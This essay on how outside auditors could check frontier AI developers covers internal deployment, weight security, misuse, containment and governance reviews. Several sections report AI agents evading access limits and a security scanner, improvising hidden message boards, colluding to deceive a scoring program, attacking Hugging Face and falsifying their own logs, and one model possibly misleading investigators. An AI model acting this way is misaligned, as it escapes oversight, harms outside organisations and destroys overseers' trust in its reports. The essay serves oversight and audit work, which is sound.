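Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026, after an alignment review, according to the model's system card as quoted in a forum post by joanv. Anthropic announced the model publicly in April, so an external audit that began with the public release would have missed the preceding weeks of internal use.

Internal deployment needs its own audit because a system can cause harm even if the company never sells it. Employees may connect a new model to valuable code and powerful computers that no customer could reach. They may also use it to build the next model, and a hidden fault in its work could carry over into later systems.

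OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems in a limited internal deployment of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it got past limits on its outside access and posted its results publicly, contrary to its instructions. In another it disguised its actions to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour because it developed over many steps that could each look acceptable.

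OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

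This sequence is close to what a staged release should look like, with a small first stage and a pause when something went wrong. An outside auditor could still have questioned the evidence for restarting. OpenAI gave no figures for the replays and judged the severity of the failures itself. It also acknowledged that a replayed model will not always attempt the same misbehaviour, so a single clean replay may be due to chance. An auditor could replay each situation many times, with and without the new safeguards, and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

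The case also shows that harm from internal use can be hard to reverse. The model had posted a method for training a small language model faster. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied it. This leak was harmless, and even useful to them, but OpenAI could not have recalled a more dangerous discovery once it had been copied.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each use before deciding whether it could resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. An auditor of internal deployment would want the company to have compiled this kind of inventory,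 listing each use of a model with its tools and safeguards, before an accident.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside examination of internal AI use so far, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to start one, might be inclined to try, and could get past the companies' safeguards.

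METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Regular reviews suit internal use better than reviews at each product launch, because a company can start using a new model internally at any time.

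The exercise was limited as an audit because any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and because METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four. The report therefore describes the general level of risk at these companies in early 2026, but readers can't tell from it whether a particular company was using its models acceptably.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can respond to a problem discovered after release by tightening a filter, banning an account or withdrawing the model. It loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. It cannot find every copy or force anyone to install a correction. Users can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. They can also keep adding better tools and scaffolding, so the model may become more dangerous years after release even if its developer does nothing.

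After a developer publishes a model's weights, a re-audit can still discover a danger, but nobody can fix the copies already downloaded. The first audit therefore has to consider what the most capable hostile user could do with the model now and might manage later. Sharkey and colleagues would forbid developers to publish weights unless a deployment audit shows that the risks are sufficiently small. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate for a permanent decision, but the burden is hard to meet because tests rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

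OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker would, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in its safety framework. Before the release, outside experts, including METR, reviewed a draft of the research and unpublished details of the fine-tuning method. OpenAI says it acted on about half of their recommendations. The experts were reviewing OpenAI's experiment, so their conclusions depended on how well OpenAI had imitated a determined attacker.

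OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download, and found that it might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public. The comparison matters because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. But each release that adds slightly to what is available raises the baseline for the next, so an auditor who considers only the latest increase could approve a series of releases that together add a great deal of danger. To prevent this, the auditor would also have to set an absolute limit on what a published model can do, and keep to it whatever other developers have released.

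## Audits of security

Security audits cover unintended access to a model, whether through theft, misuse or the model's own actions, while deployment audits cover the access a developer intends to grant. Even a sound plan to limit a dangerous hacking model to ten vetted security teams achieves little if another group can steal the model.

Sharkey and colleagues want security auditors to check how well a company protects the model and the research behind it, the product that customers use, and the world outside the company's computers, which a capable system might reach by itself. The auditors would attack the defences as well as review them.

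### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids this cost. The thief also needs the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

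Stealing a model's weights makes the safeguards on the public product irrelevant, just as publishing them does. The developer enforces filters and account bans on its own servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with manipulating a model through its prompts, which may produce unsafe behaviour for a while but does not give the attacker an unconstrained copy.

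A developer whose model weights are stolen may not know that anyone else has them. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. During that time, a terrorist group could use the model to plan a biological attack without anyone monitoring its use, or a rival government could use it to build a stronger model.

An auditor of weight security starts by finding every copy of the model's weights, because strong defences around the main store do not help if a researcher left a second copy on a less protected machine. The auditor then lists the people and programs that can read the weights, checks whether the access logs match that list, and tries to get a copy out.

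The larger a model's weights are, the longer they take to steal. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If hardware limited the connection to one megabit per second, it would take about six months, and the company would have far longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

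Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more people need to know it. The auditor therefore has to examine how the company vets its staff, who knows which parts of a design, and how it investigates leaks. A rival that steals only the design saves time, but still needs the data and computing power to train a model.

### RAND's five security levels

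RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, regular outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
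| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, deliberate attempts to steal the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

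The rising number of layers would make a large difference if the layers were independent. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through two would be one in 100, through four one in 10,000, and through eight one in 100 million. But if one administrator can switch off four layers, those four protect no better than one. An auditor should therefore look for people, passwords and software that several defences share.

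RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels (SLs) but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5) with security staff from several AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Their design puts development on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, run only approved code, and have a physical limit on outgoing data.

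The draft concentrates on what takes longest, such as buildings and specialised chips. It aims to make developers able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data planted by an attacker to corrupt a model.

### Where developers stand

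There is little public evidence of which security levels the companies have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, the SL5 draft's lead author estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She added that nobody states this publicly. Her group works with the companies' security staff, so her estimate is well informed, but outsiders cannot check it.

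Anthropic's published "ASL-3" security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state hackers only when they use broad techniques rather than new attacks designed for the target. This is close to RAND's SL3. The evaluation gave Anthropic a low score for not setting a quantitative threshold for its security measures. Without such a threshold, an auditor also has less to verify.

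Anthropic's policy of February 2026 includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This does not show that Anthropic has reached that level. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes its measures will protect the weights against most attackers, but that it cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future ones. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

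In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given physical security less attention. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes that the company's offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters, so a dishonest insider might have been able to work unobserved.

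Even if everyone keeps to the timetable, SL5 could arrive after it is needed. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company approaching that point, but they expect SL5 to become available a year or two later.

### Certificates and attacks

An auditor can assess security by comparing a company's policies, records and settings with a written standard. RAND's benchmarks include two standards that the American government uses, NIST SP 800-171 at SL3 and FedRAMP High at SL4. This method covers the whole organisation, so it may reveal problems that a short simulated attack would miss, such as a supplier that has never had a security review or former employees whose passwords still work.

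An audit that checks only whether security controls exist can miss that they would fail to stop an attacker. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and RAND warns that its security levels are not a compliance regime.

In adversarial testing, the auditor checks a company's security by trying to break in. For Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends a well-funded, elite team from outside the company that has access to designs and code and also simulates an attack by a malicious employee. If the team extracts the model weights, it has shown that the company's defenses can be beaten, even if the paperwork is in order.

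If the team fails, the result proves much less, for the same reason that a failed capability test does. Ten testers working for three months put in two and a half person-years of work, while an attacker with 1,000 experts working for two years puts in 2,000. States can also blackmail an employee or place a spy in the company years in advance, which testers cannot do.

Evidence of protection against state attackers must therefore come partly from the system's design. For example, an auditor can measure the physical limit on data leaving an enclave, which holds even if an attacker uses a technique no tester has imagined. The auditor can also save time by giving the test team an ordinary researcher's account at the start, so that the team can focus on the defences closest to the weights.

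### Misuse of the product

Many attackers do not need to steal a model, because they can open an account. The catastrophic risk is that a customer gets substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Deployment auditors already test whether the planned filters and refusals are strong enough, so a security auditor can concentrate on ways to bypass them and on what happens when someone keeps trying.

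An attacker who keeps trying can get past a filter that blocks nearly every attempt. If the filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10% per account. The attacker then needs more accounts, so the strength of the defence depends on how hard those are to get. An auditor could test this defence by attacking from many accounts and measuring how soon the company connects them.

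Developers often pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, through schemes called bug bounties. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

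An auditor with such a tool could repeat the attack after every change to a filter. But Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and the questions were fixed in advance. People may still be better at noticing an attack route that nobody thought to include.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a less protected route to a model. An auditor who attacked only the public product would have found the filters working and missed the contractors' chats. RAND lists less secure alternative routes among the ways to steal weights, and such routes can also allow misuse. The auditor needs a list of every way to reach the model and should test the weakest.

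The Next Web also reports a security incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, with no loss of weights or customer data. That response was fast, but the figure excludes any time before Anthropic learned of the incident. An auditor testing the company's incident plan should measure from the start of the simulated attack, because slow detection can do more damage than slow repair.

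### Containing the system

A sufficiently capable system can itself be an attacker. It might copy its weights to an outside computer, sabotage the company's safety research, or take over machines unrelated to its task. The worst outcome would be a running system that nobody can control or switch off.

Thiergart and colleagues classify a misaligned AI system as an insider threat. It works inside the company, holds real passwords and has legitimate reasons to use valuable computers. Many defences against human spies also work against it, including limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though they expect later versions to add some.

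An auditor of containment maps what the system can reach, including through services it shares with other systems. Sharkey and colleagues say that an AI system should not be free to pick up new code libraries or software tools, and that its developer needs a clear way to recall it or cut back its access. To test containment, an auditor could give skilled human hackers the same permissions as the system and see how far they get. This measures the strength of the containment regardless of whether a particular model tries to escape.

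OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they found an unsanctioned way to communicate through a shared internal service. Several OpenAI researchers later told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. An auditor who had interviewed those researchers in June might have found the weakness before the attack.

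### METR's investigation

An external audit can also examine a failure after it happens. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

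The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They began working together to deceive the program that scored them, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

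Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records, all of it on a small scale. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made METR's copy of the messages, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster that held them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. An auditor of containment should therefore check that a company keeps its logs where the AI systems being logged cannot access them.

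The investigation improved because METR questioned the data. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI eventually supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

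The three investigators could not read all of the records, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose. Having another company's model read a sample of the records would be a partial check, if the developer allowed it.

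OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

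METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

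The agreed scope probably limited the report more than the redactions did. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or whether the planned repairs would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* shows that METR itself wanted independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess the developer's countermeasures. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and why they thought they were doing it, but a customer or regulator would need a second investigation to learn whether it could happen again.

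### Tests that do harm

The Hugging Face attack and several other incidents that year began in tests designed to measure dangers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computers. A misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations.

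A security check could have caught the problem in Anthropic's cases, where the internet access was accidental. An evaluator could, for instance, try to contact an outside address from the test environment before starting any model, and refuse to begin if it got a reply. This check would not have caught the British institute's mistake, because the institute had given its model internet access on purpose and misjudged what the model would do with it.

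In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as capability testers prefer. The most informative tests therefore instruct a highly capable model to attack something while placing few restraints on it. If the test environment fails to contain the model, there may be nothing else to stop it.

Sharkey and colleagues anticipated this in 2023. They compared such tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They wanted evaluators to be officially certified, to assess whether the benefits justified the danger before certain experiments, and to control who receives the results. To avoid holding back a young field, they proposed applying these rules only to models considerably larger than those of the time. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard to argue that the rules are still premature.

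Certification would probably have helped with the misconfigured environment, if the certifier had inspected how the outside evaluator isolated its tests. It would have been less useful for the British institute, which is a government body with expert staff and would presumably have qualified. An assessment of the particular experiment would have protected better in that case. It would have covered what the model could reach, how soon someone would notice a problem, and whether a simulated internet would do instead. The institute later used a simulated internet for its supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra.

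The controls on information are more contentious. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that auditors report some results to regulators but not necessarily to the developer or other scientists, in case the details help someone misuse a model. But after an accident, outsiders need details to judge whether the evaluator has found the whole problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the company had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test the review covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. An outside auditor could answer many of these questions confidentially by drawing a new sample of the runs, searching it for unauthorised access and comparing the results with Anthropic's.

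## Audits of governance

Suppose an auditor searched Anthropic's evaluation runs again and found an intrusion that the company had missed. Fixing the test environment would solve one problem, but the auditor would also want to know who decided the first search was thorough enough, whether anyone disagreed, and who heard about any disagreement.

Governance auditors examine who may approve or stop a training run or a release, what the board of directors hears about it, and how news of incidents and disagreements reaches people with the power to act. They also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Sharkey and colleagues include these audits because governance affects which training, deployment and security decisions a company is likely to make. For example, if managers earn a bonus for launching on time, that incentive will affect every launch until someone removes it,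 so correcting it once could prevent many bad decisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the kind of arrangements an auditor would examine. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The board and the trust must also approve the decision to go ahead only if a major role in it is played by marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

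An auditor would want to know who decides whether that argument plays a major role, because that decision determines whether the board gets a vote. The officer also approves deployments, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it, and these jobs could conflict. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report anonymously or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by requiring that a board member be among those who receive complaints about the officer. The board gets an update on all such reports every quarter. An auditor would have to ask staff whether they trust this system enough to use it.

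### Structures, records and responsibilities

Mökander and colleagues set governance auditors three tasks, the first of which is to review the company's governance structures. Auditors compare the development process with good practice and check that the company's quality controls can catch risks specific to large models. Companies employ their own experts for this, but confirmation bias may stop those experts from recognising serious flaws. Mökander and colleagues want auditors and the company to look for risks together while keeping accountability separate from blame.

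An auditor can test a governance structure by tracing how a single warning was passed up through it. For example, OpenAI's agents improvised message boards before the attack on Hugging Face. A governance auditor would find out which researchers noticed the boards, whom they told, how serious they made it sound, and whether anyone who heard could have stopped the runs. The questions METR agreed on with OpenAI did not cover this.

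The record of development should include the model's purpose, the main design choices, the training data and the tests, in chronological order. Having to write down the reasons for a choice makes people think about what they are giving up. The record also shows later investigators what people knew at the time, which gives a company a reason to keep poor records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence that a company knew of a danger and did not respond may establish negligence in court. Staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions elsewhere. If the file on a risky decision contains no objections, an auditor should ask the people involved whether there were any.

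The map of responsibilities names the person who has to deal with each risk. Mökander and colleagues cite a study which found that commercial software for classifying people's gender from images was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. All the companies quickly improved their products after the study appeared, which suggests that they had managed the risk badly rather than lacked the technology to reduce it. At a frontier developer, the map should show who can stop a training run outside working hours, and who takes over if that person can't be reached.

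These tasks require access to documents, facilities, staff and information about how the company trained the model. Mökander and colleagues consider this especially important for high-risk projects that a company would rather not discuss in public. The full report goes to the company's managers and directors, who decide how to respond. It usually stays confidential.

### A compliance review, step by step

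In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer can pass this review even if its framework would not prevent a catastrophe. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the developer applies it are good enough to control the risk.

The reviewer begins by listing the framework's commitments, some of which are impossible to break. In 2025, Anthropic stated in its framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it would comply even if it consulted no one. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation. A commitment with a date is much easier to check. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Anthropic admitting that it completed a set of evaluations three days after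 the end of a three-month interval. But a three-day delay probably matters much less than the quality of the evaluations, so simply counting breaches can mislead.

The next step is to turn each commitment into criteria that the reviewer can test. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after the model's release. To do this, a company might name two people to monitor the safety case, review its threat models every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer can check whether each of these measures, which auditors call controls, is in place. The company, or a firm it hires, normally designs the controls before the review, so the reviewer should also consider whether they are enough to keep the promise. For example, the company may have named two monitors who have no time for the job.

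The reviewer then gathers evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four kinds, and the table applies them to the example of a reviewer who wants to know whether the right person properly approved a release:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could show about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who had the authority to approve it |
| Procedural | Approval emails, internal reports | Who approved it, and when |
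| Operational | Staff interviews, notes from meetings | Whether the approver had time to study the test results and felt free to refuse |
| Technical | System logs, evaluation results | Whether the model was already in use before the approval, and whether the results matched the summary that the approver read |

Interviews are the hardest of these to interpret. Employees may fear retaliation, believe that speaking up changes nothing, or stand to gain financially from a launch. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026, one of them wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though OpenAI disputes his account. Auditors can reduce these problems by interviewing employees privately, surveying them anonymously, and comparing what they say with the emails and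 logs.

Reviewers cannot check everything, so they test the controls on a random sample. Suppose a company approved 40 internal uses of new models in a year and skipped a required check in four cases. If the reviewer examines ten approvals, the chance of missing all four faulty ones is C(30,4)/C(40,4), or about 30%. This is the number of ways the four could all fall among the 30 approvals not examined, divided by the number of ways they could fall among all 40. Examining 20 approvals lowers the chance to about 5%. The largest training runs and releases are few enough for the reviewer to check every one.

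Finally, the reviewer reports each gap, the evidence for it, and any commitments that were too vague to assess. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company decide before the review which gaps would delay a release or a training run. Otherwise, a company in a hurry could dismiss any gap the reviewer found as unimportant. Even then, they expect the company to act only on findings it agrees with, so it could still avoid fixing a gap by disputing the finding.

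Homewood and colleagues also describe a "minimalist" review, which they think leading developers could manage as a first attempt. An accounting firm would read structural documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes, and compare them with the company's framework. The company would announce that the review had happened but would not have to publish the result, and it would not delay anything because of the review. This might help the company prepare for a stricter review, but it would give the public almost no reason to trust it more. Their more ambitious version adds procedural records and staff interviews. It also adds an AI evaluation firm, because accountants know how to run a compliance review but have little experience of frontier AI.

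### When the company can rewrite the rules

A company that cannot keep a commitment can remove it from its framework. Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped this language. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moved some of the more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state hackers, into the recommendations.

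Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself, and it cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security was not yet possible. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development.

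Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because under the old policy doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An auditor relying on the company's own measurements would have had to allow for that incentive. Williams and Freund also note that an escape clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. But they worry that Anthropic now sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that a report admitting high risk will cause less alarm than a pause would.

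The change shows that a finding of compliance may mean little. If Anthropic had deployed a model in January 2026 without the safeguards its policy required, a reviewer could have reported a breach. In March, the company might have complied by explaining a similar decision in a Risk Report. A reader who saw only clean reviews from before and after the change would not know that the standard had become easier to meet.

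Revisions can also be frequent. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a reviewer covering the 12 months to the end of July would have to apply six versions, including the one already in force. Some revisions made the policy stricter. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, from April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report.

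When a company revises its policy, a reviewer can judge each decision under the version in force when it was made, and report separately which rules the company loosened or tightened. The reviewer can also read emails and forecasts from the weeks before a change to see whether the company was about to break the rule it dropped. A reviewer could apply this check to Anthropic, which says it will try not to lower the goals in its safety roadmap simply because it cannot meet them.

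A company that loosens its rules openly would still pass. Catching that requires an adequacy review, or rules written by someone else. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it promises to commission an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The reviewer will look at procedure, not "substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without considering whether the report was correct.

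Outside experts must examine the reasoning in a Risk Report only if the report is too heavily redacted for a public reader to judge its conclusions and Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

### From a fault in governance to a catastrophe

A governance audit can prevent a catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor has a 60% chance of noticing that nobody at a company can effectively stop a dangerous release, the board then has a 50% chance of correcting this, and the correction has a 50% chance of stopping the release that would have caused the catastrophe. The audit would prevent the catastrophe only 15% of the time, even though each step is fairly likely. A lasting correction could also stop later dangerous releases.

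Mökander and colleagues think governance audits can directly reduce malicious use, because auditors review the rules on who gets access to a model. They expect audits to reduce most of the other harms on their list only indirectly, by increasing openness about what a model is for and what it cannot do.

There is good evidence that governance affects safety, but less evidence that auditing governance helps. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell an auditor about problems they have not shared with senior managers. These are plausible reasons to expect some benefit from audits at AI companies, but nobody has measured that benefit. Staff might also behave better only around the time of the audit.

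The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why governance matters and how hard it can be to audit. More than a third of the Boeing employees who represented the American regulator said in a survey that managers had put undue pressure on them. A reviewer who read only the organisation chart would have seen that these employees had a formal duty to the regulator, and might have found nothing wrong. A governance auditor can run a similar survey at an AI developer to find such pressure before it causes harm.

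The survey cannot show how much the pressure contributed to the crashes, or whether Boeing would have acted on an auditor's warning. The crashes happened even though aviation had detailed safety standards and a regulator with legal powers. Frontier AI has less of both, so an auditor who finds a similar problem at a developer may have less help getting it corrected.

### Internal audit and the board

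A company makes important decisions all year, but external auditors visit only occasionally. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that frontier developers make a major release about every 110 days. At that rate, a company audited once a year would make about three major releases between visits. An internal audit team can examine each release as it happens.

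The external auditor can use the internal audit team's work as evidence. The team's files might show which controls it tested, which ones failed and how long managers took to repair them. A serious finding that stayed open through three releases would be better evidence of the company's priorities than a written policy. But before relying on the team, the external auditor has to check it by repeating some of its tests, finding out who can dismiss its head, and looking for topics that managers removed from its plan. Gomez and colleagues note that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

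The White House accord also calls for a board committee on safety, whose minutes and papers show what the directors knew and what they did about it. An auditor can compare the papers with the original test results to see whether anyone softened the findings before they reached the board. If the testers wrote that they "could not rule out" a dangerous capability and the directors read that there was "no evidence" of one, the auditor has found a fault that neither document would show alone. The auditor can also check whether the committee has ever asked for more tests or delayed a plan.

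The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a reason to create such records. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require this person to be an outsider.

Gomez and colleagues also rate governance audits as cheaper than audits of models and slower to go out of date, because decision-making structures change less often than models do. That may be true of reporting lines, but it is less true of safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework went through five versions in under five months.

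### Scorecards and completed audits

Several organisations rate developers' governance without internal access, by scoring their policies, model documentation and public statements against a list of criteria. The 2025 evaluation that gave Anthropic a low score for setting no quantitative security threshold used this method. Scorecards do not need the company's permission, so they can cover developers that would refuse an audit. They also make developers easy to compare.

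But a company can raise its score by publishing a better policy without changing what it does. An outsider can see that a framework gives a safety officer the power to stop a release, but not whether the officer has ever used it or whether staff send difficult cases to somebody else. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. A scorecard is therefore better evidence of what a company promises than of what it does. An auditor with access to the company could use a low score to decide where to look first.

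No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a full external governance audit. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had both promised third-party compliance reviews. Anthropic's reviews should have produced at least one result by the end of 2026, but its policy does not require it to publish the findings, and it does not appear to have published any.

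METR's work comes closest to a governance audit. When it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it questioned how the company had collected and followed up its employees' answers, so it was testing internal process as well as a model. Anthropic has since named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could speak to staff. Accenture could then do much of a governance audit, if the agreement allows it to examine how managers make decisions and to publish what it finds.

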